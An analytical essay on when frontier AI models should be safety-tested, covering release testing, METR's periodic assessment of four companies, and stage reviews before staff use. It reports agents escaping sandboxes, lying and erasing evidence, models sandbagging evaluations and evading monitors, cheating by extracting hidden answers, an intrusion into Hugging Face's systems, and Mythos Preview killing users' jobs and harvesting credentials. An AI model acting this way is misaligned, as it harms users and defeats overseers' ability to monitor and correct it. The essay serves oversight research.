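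Supporters of release testing can reply that the law could fix this by making outside access a condition of release. A regulator could enforce that more easily than a rule about checkpoints, since it can see for itself when a product goes on sale.

### Saving the expensive tests for the models that need them

A large developer may train many models that never become products, and the Forum describes how companies decide which ones to assess fully. Some companies exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, unless the models are specialised in a worrying way, such as by training mainly on biological sequences.

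For larger training runs, research and evaluation teams look for reasons to expect a jump in capabilities. These include a planned major launch in the company's most capable series, a better architecture or algorithm, new kinds of input or output, and a bigger compute budget. If they expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they may work through possible threats before training starts. They can then recommend closer monitoring or changes to the training data.

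During training, developers can watch "leading indicators" such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They can track perplexity on scientific writing before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. If an indicator departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the team investigates. If further tests confirm a dangerous ability, the company can tighten security for the rest of the run and add safeguards before staff use the model. An unexpectedly low test score can also warrant investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

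This saves a lot of work, but it relies on quick tests to show when the full assessment is needed. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers can't yet reliably predict real-world abilities from benchmark gains. As with Meta's warning scores, a dangerous skill can develop without the expected signal, and the company might then exempt the model from the full assessment.

Thorough testing takes a lot of time and resources, which is another reason to do it rarely. The Forum estimates that, with current methods, benchmark comparisons take days. A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once the team has the model, and longer if the team finds something worrying. Threat simulations with human participants need control groups and enough people for a statistically meaningful result. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they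 are feasible, or even informative, for every model.

That is a strong argument against running human studies at every checkpoint, but it doesn't make release the right time for them. The Forum itself suggests running them periodically, independently of any release, and applying the findings to representative models.

### What deadlines do to the work

A launch date gives a company a reason both to finish testing and to cut it short. The best-known evidence is an April 2025 *Financial Times* article by Cristina Criddle, which Goldbach reposted in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). Criddle spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Two years later, some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week to test the model.

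OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster. This reasonably explains shorter benchmark runs, but it is less convincing for open-ended searches like the one that took two months with GPT-4, unless the automated tools can find the same problems.

The launch of GPT-4o in 2024 shows why the total length of testing can mislead. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said more than 100 outside testers had snapshots of the model for several months before deployment. But an insider quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said the company had planned the launch party "before knowing if it was safe to launch". Both accounts can be true, since testers can spend months on early snapshots but have little time with the released version.

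For later models, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong. METR's reports on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 add two testing times from September 2026.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported testing or access time |
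|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | Six months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
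| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Testing time for outsiders fell sharply between 2023 and early 2025 and has shown no steady trend since. Even the ten business days METR had in September 2026 are only half the minimum of 20 that the EU's Code of Practice calls appropriate for most systemic risks. Ten days fits the Forum's estimate of "a couple of weeks", but that estimate describes developers' own practices, and outsiders often have worse access. According to Axios, they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large evaluations in the days they have.

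Short testing periods can leave important questions open. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't establish one, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

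More time would not have solved every problem. METR usually reports a model's "time horizon", the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure reliable. METR also wanted to know whether further training would simply make models better at evading monitoring, and said that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not answer this without deep access to the company's systems.

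OpenAI later found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it, at least when OpenAI pushed it to evade them. If a model did this unprompted, a single assessment could be badly wrong, however long it lasted.

One remedy for rushed testing is a legal minimum for how long it lasts. In April 2025 Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, proposed a "minimum testing period" so that careful companies would not fall behind. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how such a rule might work for internal use. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A similar wait could apply to public release.

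A minimum testing period would remove much of the competitive reward for rushing, but evaluators would still need good access and enough staff to use the time. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead sees rushed work as a reason to stop attaching such requirements to releases.

### Versions that nobody tests

The case for testing the finished model holds only if evaluators receive that model. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times* that it was "bad practice" to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it had tested were "basically identical" to the released versions.

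Assessments still sometimes test an earlier version of a model than the one released. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, using a snapshot that it later called "Model 3 Early". Some developers are trying to use automated measurements to confirm that a model has changed little since its assessment, but the Forum considers these methods unreliable so far. Testing the final version is possible, though, since OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

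Adler's main criticism concerns model versions that developers may never build. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argues that companies should fine-tune a model for a particular dangerous task and then test how well it performs that task. For biology, that could mean training the model on specialist virology data and measuring how much help it could then give with a dangerous virus. A general-purpose model might do poorly on the same test and give a false impression of safety.

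At the time, Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to this kind of testing, and he found limited evidence that it was following through. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI had fine-tuned an older, less capable model instead of its best ones, and had not reported such results for o1 or o3-mini. OpenAI said that there was no agreed procedure for this work and that it was confident in its methods. People familiar with the tests said the work was expensive because it required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power.

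Whether the missing tests matter depends on who could make the stronger version of the model. If the developer keeps the weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model for dangerous work, ordinary users won't have access to that version. But someone who stole the weights could make it, and so could anyone if the developer published them. The developer might also train a specialised version for its own use.

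Adler's criticism is therefore a strong objection to calling current assessments thorough, but not to concentrating the effort in one assessment. Because this kind of fine-tuning takes so many resources, it is easier to do properly once for a major model than at every checkpoint. Anthropic used a less demanding substitute when it tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, on a simulated influence campaign. This test reveals abilities hidden by refusals, but not what the model could learn from specialist data.

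### Tools that arrive after release

Even a perfect test of the finished model can go out of date as users find better prompts and tools, often soon after release, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Attackers can also combine models with complementary strengths, so a release by one company may make another company's model more useful to them.

Developers also add tools after release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and extended the system card on 29 September to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI said it had built them on existing capabilities, but an agent that runs continuously has more opportunity to act without supervision than a model answering one request at a time, so the original assessment may not cover all the risks.

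Supporters of release testing reasonably reply that the assessment can include a safety margin for foreseeable improvements, and that a company that hosts its own model can tighten safeguards or withdraw access when something changes. The second approach doesn't work once the weights are public, and it offers little protection against a sudden, severe harm, which could happen before the company has time to react.

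The Forum also suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time and scheduling the next assessment based on how quickly elicitation techniques are likely to improve. This is probably the best way to deal with later gains, but the company must then retest the same model even when it has nothing new to release.

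## The case for regular checks of the strongest internal models

A company that does most of its testing just before release will test a model late if it delays the launch, and may never fully test a model it decides not to sell. Testing on a fixed schedule avoids both problems, because every few months the company or an outside evaluator assesses the most capable models inside the company, whether or not it plans to release them.

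### Harm without a release

METR's January 2025 essay describes three dangers that can arise before a model is released: theft, misuse by insiders and misaligned agents. Thieves might take both the model's weights and the research secrets needed to build a similar model. A misaligned agent might persuade or coerce people into helping it, and METR thought such an agent could cause trouble even during training.

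Earlier testing can't prevent theft of a model's weights, but it can show the company how well it needs to protect them. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast what their models would be able to do, and to avoid training any that their safeguards could not handle. Testing is more directly useful against insiders and misaligned agents, because the company can still limit who uses the model and which systems it can reach.

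METR compared advanced AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, but an AI developer has to test a new model to learn what it can do. Early testing is therefore more important for AI, because without it the developer can't tell how much security the model needs.

When a company keeps a model secret until release, the public has already been exposed to some of the risk without knowing it. METR wanted companies to disclose the dangerous capabilities they find and explain how they decide whether to scale up. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledged that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

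METR still tests models before launch. It called such testing "likely a necessary measure", though insufficient on its own, and stressed the alternatives because companies neglected them much more. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Both questions concern effects inside the company, and a release test can answer the second only after any acceleration has happened.

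### Taking requirements off the release schedule

METR's essay called for earlier tests but proposed no interval between them. Greenblatt's August 2025 post *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued for a regular schedule. The post is mainly about when companies should have to publish safety information, though Greenblatt thinks the question matters for other safety requirements too. A company can hardly describe its current models honestly unless it has tested them recently.

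Companies are in a hurry to release models, and launches are already complicated. If a safety requirement can delay a launch, Greenblatt expects staff to face heavy pressure to finish on time at the expense of quality. The short testing period for OpenAI's o3 is consistent with this. Quarterly deadlines can also cause a rush, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing cycle in 2024. But a late quarterly report doesn't delay a product, so the company has less commercial reason to cut the work short.

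Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from AI use inside companies, at least until AI has large economic effects or drives an obvious military build-up. By launch day, staff have very likely already been using the model, and a thief could have stolen it. Rules that apply only at launch imply that an unreleased model is safe. Greenblatt worries that people may act on this idea even if they know it is wrong.

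A requirement that applies at release also misses any model the company never releases. This matters most if internal models are far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate, and are good enough that human engineers mostly manage teams of AI agents. Such a gap could result from greater secrecy or from AI that speeds up AI research. A commenter on the post added that requiring risk assessments before release might discourage companies from releasing models at all, which would make secret progress more likely.

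Greenblatt therefore prefers that companies report roughly every quarter, though he thinks a deadline some time after each release, such as a month, would also be an improvement. The quarterly report could include an unreleased model if staff had used it for longer than a set period and it was noticeably more capable than the public ones. To limit the burden, regulators could apply this rule only above some absolute level of capability. They could also let a company wait a few months before publishing, so that it doesn't have to reveal its next product.

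Together, these allowances mean that if staff start using a model just after one report, outsiders might not learn about it for half a year or more. Anthropic's current Risk Reports are fairly close to this design.

### What a schedule takes for granted

On a quarterly schedule, a company can start using a new model weeks before the next report. Until then, the evidence for the new model's safety comes from an earlier model. Greenblatt accepts this as long as AI development is slow and continuous enough that the older model is a good guide to the newer one, and the safeguards have a buffer.

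Under his buffer, safeguards should be good enough for any AI that the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, and ideally within the next six. Suppose that in January a company's best agent can work unsupervised for a day, and its researchers think they could plausibly have one that works for a week by July. The monitoring in place in January should already be able to handle the July agent. If that agent arrives in May, the company has adequate safeguards even though the next report is not due until July.

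Greenblatt thinks that if progress became much faster, such a buffer would no longer be feasible and companies would have to report more often. The buffer also depends on a forecast, and the difficulty of forecasting led Anthropic to abandon its fixed sixfold buffer. Greenblatt allows for some of this uncertainty by requiring a company to prepare for what it has a reasonable chance of training, which may be well beyond what it expects. But a company that underestimates its own progress will have too small a buffer and may not know it.

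A report before any internal use would close the gap, but Greenblatt expected that it would make the rush even worse and that companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. He also pointed out that release testing already relies on earlier models in the same way. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company decided during the release process how much security a model needed, although a thief could have stolen the model at any time since training. That was reasonable only if existing security was good enough for the new model.

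### A trial at four companies

By late 2025, METR was planning regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, a new line of work announced in its *Progress Report* (2025). METR would assess each company rather than focus on one model, and then combine the results. The idea grew out of its release testing of GPT-5, which had also considered the risk from models that might soon follow.

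Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first trial. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the state of the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing, much of it in response to a detailed questionnaire designed by METR. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers contained information that was not in public documents.

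METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential details METR could disclose, and METR published a joint report on 19 May.

The assessment concerned "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR organised six key facts by means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). Opportunity depends on the company as much as on the model, so testing the model alone can't measure it.

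### What the agents could have done

To study means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. On the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

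On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Some escaped from sandboxes, lied to users or erased evidence. METR drew these incidents from public documents, private company reports, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, and outside such scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. But an agent without long-term ambitions might still start a rogue deployment, simply to get more computing power for its assigned task.

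The evidence on opportunity was more reassuring. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read this reasoning had a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. METR based this on information about the models' architecture and tests of their performance without written reasoning. The companies' monitoring had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a skilled attacker could get around it. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company did so with modest effort. METR still thought evading monitoring would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

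METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months.

This result was more useful than those of most release tests, because it put an upper limit on the danger at four companies at once. METR attributes its usefulness to the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access, and considers periodic assessment much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its launch. The access probably mattered more than the timing, since evaluators with the same models, questionnaire and confidential information could have reached many of the same conclusions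 just before a release. But they would have had less reason to look at models that the company did not intend to sell.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the trial, gives further reasons to include those models. An AI company's vast computing power makes it an attractive target for a misaligned agent. Host Rob Wiblin thinks the argument that agents are too unreliable to exploit weak security no longer holds up well. He also argues that transparency laws cover models only once companies start selling them. That is roughly true of California's public transparency reports, but the state also has rules that cover internal use.

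### Terms that protected the companies

The four companies had no right to approve the joint report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. METR gave the companies a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies kept a lot of control in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the trial without METR telling anyone. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and the published findings would have described only the companies that stayed. METR allowed this to protect its working relationships, which it depends on for access.

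The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without comment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment.

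METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes those conclusions easier to believe. But readers can't tell from the report which company has the weakest safeguards, so it puts little public pressure on that company to improve. For a regular check to hold companies to account, the companies would have to commit in advance to taking part until the end.

### One round so far

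METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, and 80,000 Hours describes the method as suitable for use every six months. As of early December, there was no public sign that a second four-company round had begun, though METR's home page now lists Amazon, along with the original four, as having worked with it to pilot risk assessments.

METR has meanwhile done more work at a single company, Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

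Other METR work from the same months was narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models. The spring trial's main achievement was to examine the strongest internal models at several companies at the same time, and none of this other work did that. METR has shown that such a check is possible, but has not yet shown that it can be done regularly.

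### Danger between two dates

The main objection to testing on a fixed schedule is that a danger may arise between two checks. METR's first assessment window closed in March 2026, and its next round was not due until late that year. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

In the spring assessment, METR had nevertheless found that agents routinely overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks. METR later investigated the incident, and Charnock and colleagues report that one of the models' main motivations was to understand how the test would score them. An extra assessment in June might have given OpenAI a more specific warning, but it would have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had then fixed the containment or stopped the tests.

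Faster progress makes the objection stronger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. At double the pace, a six-month buffer has to cover what used to be a year of progress. Progress may still be continuous enough for one model to be evidence about the next, but that evidence goes out of date sooner.

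The same data, however, support checking internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with the Mythos class and otherwise steady progress. Including the internal models rules out that interpretation and makes the acceleration clear. A company or regulator that waited for releases would have learned later that its testing interval had become too long.

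A report published on schedule can also leave the most important question open. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. More frequent tests might not have resolved this doubt, because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A faster outside review would at least have made the doubt public while the models were newer.

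The best reply to the objection is to keep the scheduled assessments and add others in response to specific events. Charnock and colleagues recommend a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. They regard periodic reviews with such follow-ups as an interim step until continuous assessment is feasible. Scheduled assessments can still help find problems that nobody has noticed, because they go ahead even when the company sees no reason for them.

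Companies could also shorten the interval, as Greenblatt suggests for times of rapid progress, but they couldn't shorten it much for assessments as deep as METR's. The spring trial took 92 days from the start of the assessment window to publication, so evaluators working at that speed on a quarterly schedule would have to begin each round as soon as they published the previous one.

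## The case for a check before each stage, starting before staff use

Stage checks close the gap that a fixed schedule leaves between assessments. A model must pass a review before it moves to its next stage, such as from research to staff use, so the timing depends on what the company wants to do with the model rather than on the date.

The full version of this view has four checks, each aimed at the dangers that the next step adds:

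- Before a large training run, the model doesn't exist yet. The company can only review its forecasts, its security and the isolation of the machines it will train on.
- Before staff use, evaluators can test the model itself and ask what it might do with access to internal systems.
- Before the model helps build its successor, they can ask whether it might damage that work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers several ways this could happen, including a model that poisons the training data of future models or undermines safety research.
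- Before release, they can add tests for misuse by the public.

### How stage checks differ from a calendar

Suppose a company finishes a model on 10 January, gives it to staff at once and releases it on 10 May. If the company runs assessments at the end of each quarter, staff will have used the model for more than eleven weeks before the first assessment. If it checks before each stage instead, it tests the model before anyone uses it for ordinary work and again before release.

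Quarterly testing works better than stage checks if the model stays inside the company all year. If staff gave the model better tools in August, a quarterly assessment would cover the change by the end of September, but no stage check would be due unless the company treated the new tools as a new stage.

Stage checks also become more frequent when progress speeds up. A company that produces new models twice as often has to run twice as many checks, without anyone having to notice the acceleration and shorten the testing interval. Stage checks also provide evidence from the new model itself, whereas a company between two scheduled assessments has to argue from evidence about the previous model. That argument is weakest after a large jump in capability. Anthropic gave it less weight than usual for Claude Mythos Preview because the gap between that model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps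 between earlier releases.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues similarly want developers to write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that the model is safe to deploy. Such a rule would cover models that never go on sale. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 document, describes one such model, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic intends only for internal use.

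### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI published its account of this system on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

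| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence before entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues (proposed in September) |
| Staff use | The internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it |
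| Release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment training, classifiers and investigation after the fact | Further safety tests, automated attacks, a review of warnings from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. A model at this stage hasn't finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one. Researchers also run larger set-ups than customers do, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

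The move to staff use removes most of that isolation, and OpenAI calls it a large change in risk. Before the move, evaluators test for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. They also replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model would have behaved. Other tests measure "monitorability", meaning how easy the model is to monitor, which is higher if it writes down its intention to cheat before cheating. OpenAI then adds the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does for staff.

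These tests mostly measure what the model tends to do and whether OpenAI would notice, rather than the most it can do. That emphasis is reasonable when the users are employees. But OpenAI still needs capability tests at this point, because its rules require extra protection before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

The review before training is the least developed. OpenAI would like to base it on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity's risk is acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. One for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach outside systems. Narrower claims would support this, such as that the machines have no route to the internet, that OpenAI's strongest models have tried to break out and failed, and that staff can halt the model's output within 35 seconds. A reviewer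 can then challenge each claim separately. The claim about the internet would have failed in September, when a model in training gained limited internet access.

OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so we can't infer from it whether a routine review would have stopped the run.

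OpenAI also judges its own evidence. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage and a board committee oversees the process, but the Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership reject the group's recommendations. Outside testers take part only before release, and only for the most capable models. An outsider therefore has little way to tell whether a model passed the review before staff use or how demanding that review was.

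### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview describe one such check in much more detail. Until early 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new snapshot as soon as its tests during training suggested that the model was ready. Early results from the training of Mythos Preview suggested that the model was very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic delayed widespread internal use of a model for a 24-hour alignment review.

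During those 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model acts on a computer on its own. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous-capability tests and replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

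Anthropic's staff got the first version of the model on 24 February. The company then gave access to a few outside customers, some of whom had used the model for several weeks by the time it was announced on 7 April. Anthropic restricted it to cyber defence by selected organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The 24-hour review therefore came 42 days before the public learned of the model.

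In the review, the model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and the testers saw no sign of a consistent harmful goal, a conclusion Anthropic still held in April. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong.

But the testers missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model in use. One early version, asked to end a single evaluation job, shut down every user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another posted an employee's code publicly against the employee's wishes. Early versions also searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and in a few cases tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant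 incidents in internal use, nearly all from early versions. It admits it did not know the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff.

Part of the explanation is statistical. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, testers need about 3 ÷ *p* sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 sessions would therefore take about 30,000 sessions. Anthropic's standard automated audit has 2,300, which would give about a 21% chance of seeing it. An audit can improve these odds by choosing scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic ran a scaled-up version for the review. But Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and an audit of this size could not be expected to find something that rare by chance.

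The other part is realism. Anthropic was most worried about long sessions on networked computers, which its automated auditor struggled to imitate. A small group of testers could not match the variety of work the whole staff would give the model, and Anthropic found that having only 24 hours encouraged them to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

The review was also narrow. None of the assessments Anthropic lists tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, the ability on which Anthropic later based its release decision. A review of alignment alone may be enough before trusted staff use the model, but it is little help in estimating how much a thief would gain by stealing it.

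The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. The review caused only one day's delay. Anthropic thinks it was worth doing and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the real tools. The experience is mainly evidence against treating passing the review as permission for unrestricted use.

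### A wait before the model helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would put a delay at a different point. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the devices that slow a nuclear reactor.

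Anthropic has started with a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

Critics mostly object that the proposal would slow AI development very little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, test it with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

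Waiting to give researchers a new model slows their work only a little, because they keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If the new model would make research 20% faster, then during a 60-day wait they do work that would have taken 50 days with it, so they lose only 10 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 30. A wait therefore loses more time after a big jump in ability, which is also when the company knows least about its new model.

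In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14 days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop the car. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous level, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

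Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei had already argued in the essay that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it.

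These criticisms are strong if the purpose is to gain years, but they matter less if it is to test the model, because 60 days is a long time for an evaluation. Mythos Preview had one day of testing before staff use, and METR had ten business days with some later models before release. Even 14 days would allow many more sessions and much longer ones.

But a wait only helps testing if someone runs tests during it, and Anthropic's 14-day rule only restricts using the new model for research on more capable models. Staff can use it for other work from the first day. Mythos Preview made an employee's code public, and the same thing could have happened during the 14 days if the code was not for that research. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover staff use in general.

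### Should internal use trigger a check?

Greenblatt, who prefers quarterly reports, expected that a requirement before internal use would make rushing worse. There is good reason to expect this, because AI now does a growing share of the research at these companies, and every day without the newest model slows the work they care about most. Anthropic chose 24 hours for a model it was already worried about.

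The minimum testing period that annawang proposes would weaken the incentive to rush. It could get longer over time, because problems with large groups of agents, long tasks and memory take longer to find. An auditor could let a company use a particular checkpoint sooner in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it. A minimum period answers the objection only if it applies to competitors too. A company that waits alone is still at a disadvantage, which is presumably one reason Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.

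Deciding what counts as a new model is harder. A developer may save checkpoints every few days and give staff a series of them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If each needs a full review, reviewing would be constant work, but if only the first does, later versions could become much more capable without one.

Under annawang's plan, a model family needs a waiting period before staff use once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete one. Training continues during the wait. If the wait were ten days and a new checkpoint came out each week, staff would work with a version that is at least ten days old. Annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Delaying training could also let improved methods accumulate and produce a bigger jump in capability later.

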